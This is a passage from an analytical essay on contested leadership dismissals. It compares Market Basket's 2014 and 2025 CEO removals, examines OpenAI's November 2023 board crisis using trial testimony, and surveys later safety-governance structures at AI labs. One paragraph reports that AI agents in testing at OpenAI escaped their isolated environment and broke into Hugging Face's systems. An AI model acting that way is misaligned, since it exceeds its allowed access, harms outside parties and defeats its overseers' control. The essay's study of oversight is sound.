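Two boards of Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, dismissed the same popular chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, 11 years apart, and only the second dismissal lasted. Market Basket is not a safety-critical organization and is included only for this comparison.

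In June 2014 a relative switched sides in a family feud, which gave Demoulas's cousins a majority of the shares and then of the board. The new majority dismissed him for refusing to meet with directors or give them information. Several senior managers resigned in solidarity, and hundreds of employees rallied outside a store in Chelsea, Massachusetts, according to GBH (2025).

Hundreds of warehouse workers and drivers refused to deliver fresh produce, according to Boston 25 News. Kochan (2014) counted 25,000 employees in *What the Market Basket deal says about American workers*, so even 900 people would have been less than 4 percent of the workforce. But without deliveries, all 71 stores ran short. Suppliers stopped filling orders and customers shopped elsewhere. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly went bankrupt. In August the cousins agreed to sell their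 50.5 percent stake to Demoulas and his three sisters for $1.6 billion, and Demoulas returned as chief executive.

Demoulas said he had nothing to do with the walkout. Laster (2026), the Delaware judge in the later dispute, *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, did not believe him. Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the other side of the family fired him. The staff's loyalty may have been sincere, but his senior managers had thought about how to use it.

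### The same chief executive in 2025

After the buyout the sisters together owned about 61 percent of the company and Demoulas about 28 percent. He shut them out of its affairs, and between 2019 and 2023 they put three outside directors on the five-member board. In August 2024 those directors asked him for budgets, a say in large building projects, meetings with other managers and a successor who was not one of his children. He made no real progress on any of it. One of the three had privately given him an A for running the business and a D for handling the family and the succession, so the quarrel was not about his results.

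In April 2025 the directors heard from Demoulas's nephew, who ran part of the business, that his uncle's lieutenants were telling managers to be ready to choose sides. A retired executive had heard the same. One director later conceded that he had not tried to verify the reports. Demoulas then paid the staff a $15 million bonus to thank them for 2014, without asking the board.

Before they acted, the three directors hired lawyers and three public relations firms, and formed a committee that left out the director most likely to warn Demoulas. On 28 May they suspended him, his two main lieutenants, two of his children and his brother-in-law, all with pay. One of the lieutenants, Joseph Schmidt, told CNHI that the arrival of the directors and a security team at headquarters was like "people storming the castle".

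In a press release reprinted in Blue Book Services' *Market Basket board suspends CEO amid investigation* (2025), the board announced an investigation and cited allegations that Demoulas had begun planning a work stoppage. WBUR (2025) reported that the company also promised not to change pay, benefits or the popular profit-sharing plan.

This time there was no mass walkout. In June the board said the stores were running as usual, according to The Boston Globe's *What’s happening inside Market Basket?*, and other executives took over the suspended managers' work. Schmidt and the other lieutenant, Tom Gordon, visited more than 25 company sites to rally support, although the board had barred them. The board dismissed both in July, and the company won a court injunction against them. Customers were also more divided than in 2014, according to Northeastern University's D'Amore-McKim School of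 Business.

There is little direct evidence of what ordinary employees thought. In *Market Basket's Next Walkout Might Start in The Merrimack Valley*, LeBlanc quotes two of them from June 2025. The older one would have walked out again. The younger one did not remember 2014 and asked, "Why's it on us?" According to the Granite Post, Schmidt and Gordon spoke of a growing "culture of fear" in the company. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but if they were right, some people stayed at work out of fear, not because they accepted the decision.

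The investigators interviewed 24 current and former employees and concluded in September that Demoulas had condoned, and probably organized, a plan for another walkout. The investigators worked for the law firm that advised the board and later represented it in court, so the inquiry was hardly neutral. After mediation failed, the board dismissed him on 9 September, 104 days after suspending him, and made the finance chief interim chief executive.

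The directors then asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to confirm the dismissal, and Laster ruled for them on 20 April 2026. By trial, nobody disputed that they had the legal power to dismiss Demoulas. He argued that they had acted in bad faith to benefit his sisters, but he had to prove this and could not. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court upholds a decision by independent, informed directors if they acted in good faith and had a rational basis, even if it was not the best decision. Laster wrote that only time would tell whether their decisions turned out well.

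Demoulas did not appeal, although his spokesperson still called his removal a coup. The directors had complained, among other things, that they learned of a new site in Scarborough, Maine, minutes before the public did. The new management scheduled that store's opening for 6 November 2026, according to WCYY's *Market Basket Sets Grand Opening Date For Scarborough, Maine, Store* (2026).

### The six predictors in both pairs

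| Predictor | Presidential guards, 3 to 15 January 2025 | Market Basket, 2014 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside options | Worse, as guards stood to lose jobs and pensions | Probably better, with US unemployment near 4 percent instead of 6 |
| Visibility of others' choices | Guards linked arms, then mostly stayed out of sight | High in 2014, when staff saw protests, and in 2025, when they saw colleagues at work |
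| Senior layer | United, then divided | Several resigned in 2014, but most kept working in 2025 |
| Reasons and fair procedure | Stronger, after a failed legal objection and a second warrant | Stronger, with an investigation and a promise about pay |
| Outside enforcement | Much stronger | Somewhat stronger, with an injunction against two executives |
| Replaceability | No change | Easier, with an insider ready to take over instead of two outsiders |

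Replaceability cannot explain what happened in South Korea, because Yoon was as hard to replace on 15 January as on 3 January. Outside options cannot explain the difference between the two Market Basket disputes, because staff could probably have found other jobs more easily in 2025, which should have made a revolt more likely. Visibility does not explain that difference either, because being able to see colleagues helps a revolt only if some of them are taking part.

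The other three predictors changed in the expected direction in both organizations, and the evidence is strongest for the senior layer. In South Korea, the man in charge still wanted to fight on 15 January, but he needed the managers and guards below him to carry out his orders. At Market Basket, the board dismissed Demoulas and two executives in 2014 and eight more employees a month later, but removing the leader's allies did not end the protests. The executives who remained in 2025 made more of a difference because they kept the stores supplied.

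Police clearly mattered in Seoul. Outside enforcement is a weaker explanation at Market Basket, because the Delaware court ruled seven months after the dismissal and the injunction covered only two people. The case for fair procedure is weaker still, since nobody has shown that it changed the minds of the guards or the shop staff. The suspension may have helped for a more practical reason, which is that staff had no final decision to protest against for more than three months and got used to working without Demoulas in that time.

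Ownership, which is not among the six, also changed at Market Basket. In 2014 the cousins were willing to sell, so a walkout could end with Demoulas in control. In 2025 his sisters held a majority, and a director had noted a year earlier that an outside investor was unlikely to put up the $1.2 billion needed to buy out one branch of the family. Employees who wanted Demoulas back would have had trouble seeing how a walkout could achieve that.

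### The memory of the first round

The South Korean comparison is cleaner than the Market Basket one because the same guards faced the same demand 12 days later. Market Basket hired new people and grew to 90 stores in the 11 years between its two tests, so it had changed much more.

In both organizations, people also remembered what had happened before. The police brought ladders and thousands of officers because a smaller force had failed. Market Basket's directors suspended Demoulas's allies because they feared another walkout like the one in 2014. In the equation, memory adds a term to round 2 that round 1 lacks, so subtracting one round from the other does not remove it. Memory can also help either side. Older employees at Market Basket knew that a walkout could succeed, but also that the last one had almost destroyed their employer.

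In both pairs, the formal authority lost the first time and won the second. Learning from defeat could therefore explain both results without any of the six predictors, although the police and the directors used what they learned largely to change those predictors. An organization whose formal authority won the first time and lost the second would distinguish much better between the two explanations.

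## OpenAI's board and the five days of November 2023

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went through only one such confrontation, so there is no later one to compare it with. But a lawsuit later put most of the people involved under oath, and some of their text messages from the time became court exhibits. Few contested dismissals have left as much evidence of what people knew and feared when they chose a side.

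### A board that answered to a mission

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a company that it controlled and that could take investors' money. Microsoft became the company's largest investor and in 2023 agreed to put in another $10 billion.

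The nonprofit's board appointed OpenAI's chief executive and could dismiss him, and investors had no vote in either decision. The bylaws also let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. Most directors were independent, and OpenAI (2023) stated when it announced Altman's dismissal that the independent directors held no equity.

David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. He said it is appropriate for directors to fire a chief executive if they decide he is not advancing the mission (Piedmont Exedra). OpenAI's directors could therefore accept a large fall in the company's value if the mission required it. Investors and employees with equity would lose money from such a decision, and the directors needed those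 employees to carry it out.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman, who was president and chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors had left earlier that year. Sutskever later testified that he had for at least a year considered replacing Altman, but that this was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

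The board knew little about the company except what Altman told it, so E, the probability that the principal is informed in Aghion and Tirole's model, was low. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto). OpenAI's later directors replied that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That may explain why nobody thought to tell the board, but it also shows that management decided what the board needed to know.

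### A memo that nobody checked

In a deposition on 1 October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Sutskever said he had discussed his concerns with the three outside directors, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the directors should dismiss Altman.

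Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Some of the claims had passed through several people. For example, Sutskever had heard the memo's account of why Altman left his previous job at Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, from Murati. According to the memo, she had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not speak to Jason Kwon, an executive whose opinion Altman had misrepresented, according to the memo, in a dispute over whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not talked to the people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to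 him. The memo suggested several people for the board to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them.

Sutskever said he had since learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

The outside directors relied on more than the memo. Toner testified that the concerns Sutskever and Murati raised had materially advanced the board's existing ones, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. But the memo's weaknesses limited what the directors could say in public. If they had published it, Lightcap or Kwon could have disputed it within hours, and staff would have learned that much of it came from Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive.

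### From Thursday's signatures to Tuesday's deal

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call at about noon the next day.

The public statement followed within the hour. The board's stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no example. The directors predicted a "seamless transition". They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, left too. Microsoft had about a minute's notice of the announcement, and other investors had none.

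Over the weekend, investors including the venture capital firms Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global began pressing for Altman's return. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. On Saturday, the press reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but the deadline passed without a deal.

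That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever testified that the proposal would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, though he did not know which side had suggested it. He joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. They were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he remembered the other directors being much more supportive, especially Toner.

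On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati planned to rehire Altman and Brockman, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video site Twitch, after two other candidates had reportedly declined. The board told staff that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Nadella that she did not endorse this.

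Altman and Murati exchanged 78 messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked how her meeting with the board was going, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." Altman offered to walk away if that would help. He also asked whether it was time to send the board a letter from the employees. She answered that it would not matter because the directors did not care if everyone quit.

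In those same hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. It also offered jobs to OpenAI's other employees and said it would match their pay.

In a letter released on Monday 20 November, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal. About 738 of some 770 employees (96 percent) had signed by that evening, and Field gives a later figure of more than 750.

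Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed on Altman's return, and he was chief executive again on Wednesday. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. The technology executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an independent investigation.

The old board reversed its decision, though it won some concessions. Altman got his job back, and three of the four people who had dismissed him could not vote on the next decision. At the WhidbeyHealth hospital district, one commissioner's change of mind had ended the majority, but OpenAI's board was still split three to one against Altman after Sutskever switched sides, and it still had the legal power to refuse when it gave in.

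### Witnesses with something at stake

*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. An advisory jury found on 18 May that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict without ruling on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026; OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

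The testimony is still useful, but few of the witnesses were neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to them losing their board seats. Altman was a defendant. Sutskever estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and he said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Messages from that weekend deserve more weight than explanations people gave years later.

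### Loyalty to Altman

The earliest resignations are the best evidence of loyalty. Brockman and the three researchers left on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and before anyone could know how many colleagues would follow. Other motives are still possible, since Brockman had just lost the chairmanship and all four had skills that any AI company would pay for.

Over the weekend, hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of Altman. Many also wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which suggests they were at least as attached to their colleagues as to him.

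By Monday a signature had become weak evidence of loyalty, as the captain's bet shows. An employee who thinks the board is right and feels some duty to stand by it might have an attachment to Altman (a) of −0.5. If her possible gain (G) and loss (L) are both 1, she signs only if she puts Altman's chances above (L − a) / (G + L), or 75 percent. If Microsoft's offer cuts L to 0.1, that threshold falls to 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55 percent. Once she sees hundreds of names on the list, including a director's, she may well put his chances above that and sign, even though she still agrees with the board.

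The numbers are invented, but some of the people who signed had much stronger objections to Altman than this employee does. Sutskever had recommended his dismissal. Murati had supplied most of the evidence, and in 2022 she had complained to Altman in writing about the "chaos and churn" caused by constant panic. Because both of them signed, the number of signatures is not a reliable measure of personal loyalty to Altman.

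### Money

Employees who hoped to sell shares at the $86 billion valuation had a reason to want Altman back, because his return made the sale more likely. The sale went ahead after he returned.

But an employee who cared only about money could have left the signing to others, since one more name on a list of 700 hardly changes the chance of success. Money explains why so many employees wanted the letter to succeed, but their decision to sign had more to do with how little they risked by signing and how awkward it was to be among the few who hadn't.

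The financial explanation also doesn't fully fit the threat to leave. Staff who moved to Microsoft would have given up the share sale, so the threat made financial sense only if Microsoft's promise to match their pay covered that loss. Some may have expected that they would never have to carry out the threat.

Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity when the board dismissed Altman, though his lawyer would not let him say what it was worth. A researcher could test whether money influenced employees by comparing how much equity each person held with how early they signed the letter calling for Altman's return. No such comparison is public, and knowing who had signed by the end would help little because almost everyone had.

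### Fear that the company would collapse

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, had become worried that the company cared more about products than safety. She signed the letter opposing the board anyway. According to Business Insider's report on her trial testimony, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she said she signed only because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety. She believed Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

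Her explanation suited Musk's lawyers, who had called her, because it made the letter look less like support for Altman. But other signatories, including people who were not Musk's allies, gave the same reason. Sutskever told the court that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

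Murati's messages support her testimony. On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement that would bring the team together, saying it was very important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk). She wrote this to get something done that day, not to persuade a jury. But the same messages show that she helped organize the pressure on the board. She told Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign" and reported that Sutskever had signed "our petition".

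On Monday, OpenAI still had its models and computers. More than 100 of its customers had reportedly contacted Anthropic, but the collapse that employees feared would have come mainly from their own departure. Each signature made that departure more believable, which gave the next person a better reason to sign. The purser in the ferry example was in the same position.

A secret ballot might have given much the same result. Secrecy protects people from their colleagues' disapproval, but Campbell and Sutskever described a fear about what their colleagues would do, which secrecy would not have removed.

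### The board's silence

Employees learned on Friday that Altman had not been candid, but not about what. In their letter, they attacked "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". Murati testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

The board's silence does not explain her choice very well, because she knew more than almost anyone. She had provided much of the material, and she told Altman in a message that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons". The silence probably mattered far more to employees who had no other source. They had only one sentence from four directors, most of whom they rarely saw, to weigh against the resignations of colleagues they admired.

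According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Altman has said that he was ready to accept the dismissal until other people fought back. TheZvi, in *OpenAI #16*, thought The New Yorker's 2026 reporting gave a different picture. Either way, staff were hearing one side's account from people they knew.

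Sutskever did not foresee how employees would react. He denied under oath a newspaper's report that he had expected them to cheer, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". If the board shared that expectation, it had little reason to prepare an explanation for staff.

Fear that the company would collapse best explains why nearly all employees signed the letter, because it could move both those who admired Altman and those who distrusted him. The Friday resignations and the threat to the share sale set off that fear. The board's silence then left employees with no reason to think the company could do well under someone else.

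### The case for the directors

Toner testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. As an example, McCauley said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the internal safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo before a launch.

In December 2023, Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). The episode is therefore a less direct test of safety authority than a halted launch would be. But a board that relies on its chief executive to report whether safety reviews have taken place cannot use its safety authority if it does not believe him. The directors argued that they could no longer supervise the company, and supervision was the reason the nonprofit controlled it.

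The directors could also defend their secrecy. They were about to accuse a well-connected man of manipulating people, and they feared that with warning he would talk or pressure his way out of it. His allies organized so quickly on Friday evening that the fear seems reasonable, but secrecy also kept the directors from finding out how much support he had.

The executives and directors also disagreed about what the board was supposed to protect. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. An OpenAI lawyer told her that she would breach her duties as a director if she stayed and the company fell apart. Toner had a point in principle, since a nonprofit that must always preserve its company has no real power over it. Sutskever agreed that he could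 imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but for him this was "definitely" not one of them. To employees who had spent years building OpenAI, Toner's remark also came close to confirming that the board would let it fail.

### The critics and the WilmerHale review

Altman denied the central charge in court. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to California Insider, and he expressed regret for the misunderstandings. Taylor, who had by then chaired OpenAI's board for more than two years, testified in his favour.

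Even someone who accepts the testimony against Altman can object to how the directors acted on it. The four relied on a memo whose author had not checked it. They did not give Altman a hearing or prepare Microsoft, which supplied most of the computing power, and they had no successor who would defend them. Toner had also published a paper in October that praised Anthropic and criticized OpenAI. Sutskever considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her. The board's later discussion of handing OpenAI to Anthropic gave anyone who suspected its motives another reason to do so.

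The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow, who reported on Altman for The New Yorker, says that the departing directors had demanded an inquiry as a condition of leaving. WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board. The lawyers had found "a breakdown in trust" between him and the previous directors (Fortune, 2024) and had concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal" (Mandaro, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman and Adds Three Other Directors*).

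A board may dismiss a chief executive it does not trust even if nothing he has done obliges it to, and OpenAI's summary of the review of Altman's dismissal accepted that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. The summary also stated that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. It criticized the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, and without warning important partners or letting Altman respond.

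OpenAI published only this summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence about Altman's honesty. Farrow contrasts it with WilmerHale's published reports on Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of pages. The summary's criticism of the board's procedure is easier to accept because Sutskever's deposition independently supports it.

### Six predictors and one missing ally

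| Predictor | OpenAI, November 2023 | Side it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Outside options | Excellent, with a job at Microsoft for everyone by Monday | Altman |
| Visibility of others' choices | High, through online posts and then a signed letter | Altman |
| Senior layer | Murati and other executives worked for his return, and Sutskever changed sides | Altman |
| Reasons and fair procedure | One vague sentence, no hearing and no prior investigation | Altman |
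| Outside enforcement | No court or regulator stepped in, while investors pushed against the board | Altman, indirectly |
| Replaceability | Two interim chiefs in three days, and investors who wanted only him | Altman |

None of the six predictors favoured the board, so the outcome was to be expected, but it doesn't show which predictor mattered most. The order of events gives some evidence, since the directors were already discussing their own resignation on Saturday, before Microsoft made its offer. The offer made the letter much safer to sign, but the board was in serious trouble without it.

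The directors could have suspended Altman with pay while outside lawyers investigated, as Market Basket's directors did in 2025. This would have answered the complaint about procedure, but it would not have saved the share sale or kept Brockman from resigning. The directors still could not have stopped Microsoft from hiring people, and several weeks of uncertainty might have frightened employees even more.

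Publishing detailed reasons on Friday would also have been risky, because no one had verified much of the memo. If the board had told Microsoft in advance, Nadella might have responded more calmly, or someone there might have warned Altman.

Public support from Murati is the change most likely to have altered the result. She led research, product and safety, and the board had named her as successor. If she had told the staff on Friday that she shared the board's concerns and would run the company, she would have divided the senior leadership and given employees a leader they knew and an explanation from someone who worked with Altman every day. The signatories complained in their letter that the board had replaced her "against the best interests of the company", which suggests that many of them would have worked for her.

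Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own concerns had contributed to it. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had said that she would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the decision, but Toner thought Murati had to do that herself.

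Toner blames Murati, but Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. She had complained about how he managed, and the directors seem to have taken this as support for removing him. If they had asked her before 16 November what she would tell the staff, they would have had either a successor prepared to defend the decision or a strong reason to postpone it.

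## Safety authority in AI labs since 2024

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and two years later the company renegotiated who would hold that power. It wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, pressed for a different plan. In October 2025 they let the revised plan go ahead in return for commitments from OpenAI.

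### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

The commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) largely match those in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. A Delaware company's board normally chooses its chief executive, so the nonprofit can remove Altman if the company's directors agree, or if it replaces them with people who do. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

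The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board has the most direct safety authority. It can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed to give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

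In 2023 no regulator backed the OpenAI board's authority. Under an agreement with California, OpenAI must now notify the state before it materially changes its safety committee's authority, and give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute over the agreement. The court could uphold the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, but it could not make researchers stay if those directors dismissed Altman.

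The agreement can end only if both sides consent, but they could also agree to weaken it. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes because its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### The people who would have to use these powers

Lawyers and advocates who had opposed the restructuring checked OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. Their report, Not For Private Gain (2026), found that every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. To overrule the company, nearly all of the nonprofit's directors would therefore have to overrule a board on which they also served. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

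Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, announced on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He would fill that second place if he stays off the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. On the committee, he can question OpenAI's researchers as a fellow specialist, which the directors of 2023 mostly could not do.

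Even expert committee members may still lack information. They are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for them full-time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in.

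It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, its E, the probability that it is informed, may be low, like that of NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident. These models were also still in testing, so a power to halt releases would not have stopped them. The committee also oversees development, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines what the committee can veto.

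Management makes the day-to-day decisions. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. A model "may be deployed" once the remaining risk is acceptable, but the framework does not specify who decides. It refers readers to OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework for details. The April 2025 version of that document leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, and lets the board reverse it. The board's safety committee would therefore usually have to step in after Altman or his delegate had approved a release.

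OpenAI has also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. The change could spread expertise through the company, but it leaves the committee without a single team to consult on these risks.

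### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic gives part of its formal authority to a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people who have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its directors. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

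| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| A | Investors, including the public | One per share on general matters |
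| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The trust acts through the directors it elects. To halt a release or replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei, it would need directors willing to do so. Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs the board.

Suppose the board has seven members and the trust chose four of them. If the other three support Amodei, all four must vote to dismiss him, and one change of mind keeps him in office, as at WhidbeyHealth. The trust could replace a director who wavered, but doing so during the dispute might make it look as if the trust had lost control of the directors it chose.

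Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. They must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They can cite that purpose or the people affected to justify blocking a profitable model, but colleagues can argue for releasing it by citing stockholders' financial interests, which OpenAI's directors may not consider in a safety decision.

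### Who can overrule the trust

Investors could originally override the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that a supermajority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. In June 2026, Fortune still called this power a "kill switch".

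*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an outsider's reading of the company's charter before the public offering, concluded that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers while the trust's special shares existed. Even if the charter protected those shares, a separate agreement could have let stockholders change the trust that held them.

Anthropic's public offering shifts the balance of power between its trust and its founders. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders will be able to overrule the trust if the employees join them. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, and he regards the trust as a good general governance body but not an AI safety body.

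If he is right, employees could settle a dispute between the trust and the founders by voting. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023, so they had to threaten to leave. A vote would be less destructive, because employees could support the founders without endangering the company, and the votes of those who preferred the trust would also count. But a vote would also make it easier for staff to defeat a safety decision. Many own ordinary shares that could lose value if a release were cancelled, and most work for the founders every day and rarely meet a trustee.

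### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive and holds a majority of the shareholder votes. He could soon replace any directors who dismissed him, so he can take away the formal authority of any body above him. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares their arrangements with the one Anthropic's founders have chosen. The leaders of Meta and xAI do not need their staff's loyalty to defeat the board, but the staff can still resist them.

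Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes. Alphabet can stop a release or dismiss the head of the laboratory as it could any other executive. It would still have to persuade the researchers to stay, as OpenAI's board had to. But it could wait much longer for them to calm down, because it has other businesses and doesn't need an outside investor to fund the laboratory.

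In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 AI developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. In most of the policies, it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Developers also tended to write that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development.

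The gap between best and typical practice was widest for governance. A company that adopted the strongest commitment any developer had made on each governance criterion would score 75 percent, but the median score was 20 percent. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on involving internal auditors.

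Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a developer with a vague policy may still act responsibly. They also used a standard that one of them had helped to write, and companies have since revised their policies. But vagueness about who decides matters in a confrontation. When Milgram's two experimenters disagreed, some participants tried to work out which one was in charge. An engineer at a laboratory with an unclear policy might have the same trouble if a safety officer told her to stop and a product manager told her to continue.

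### Decisions that stood

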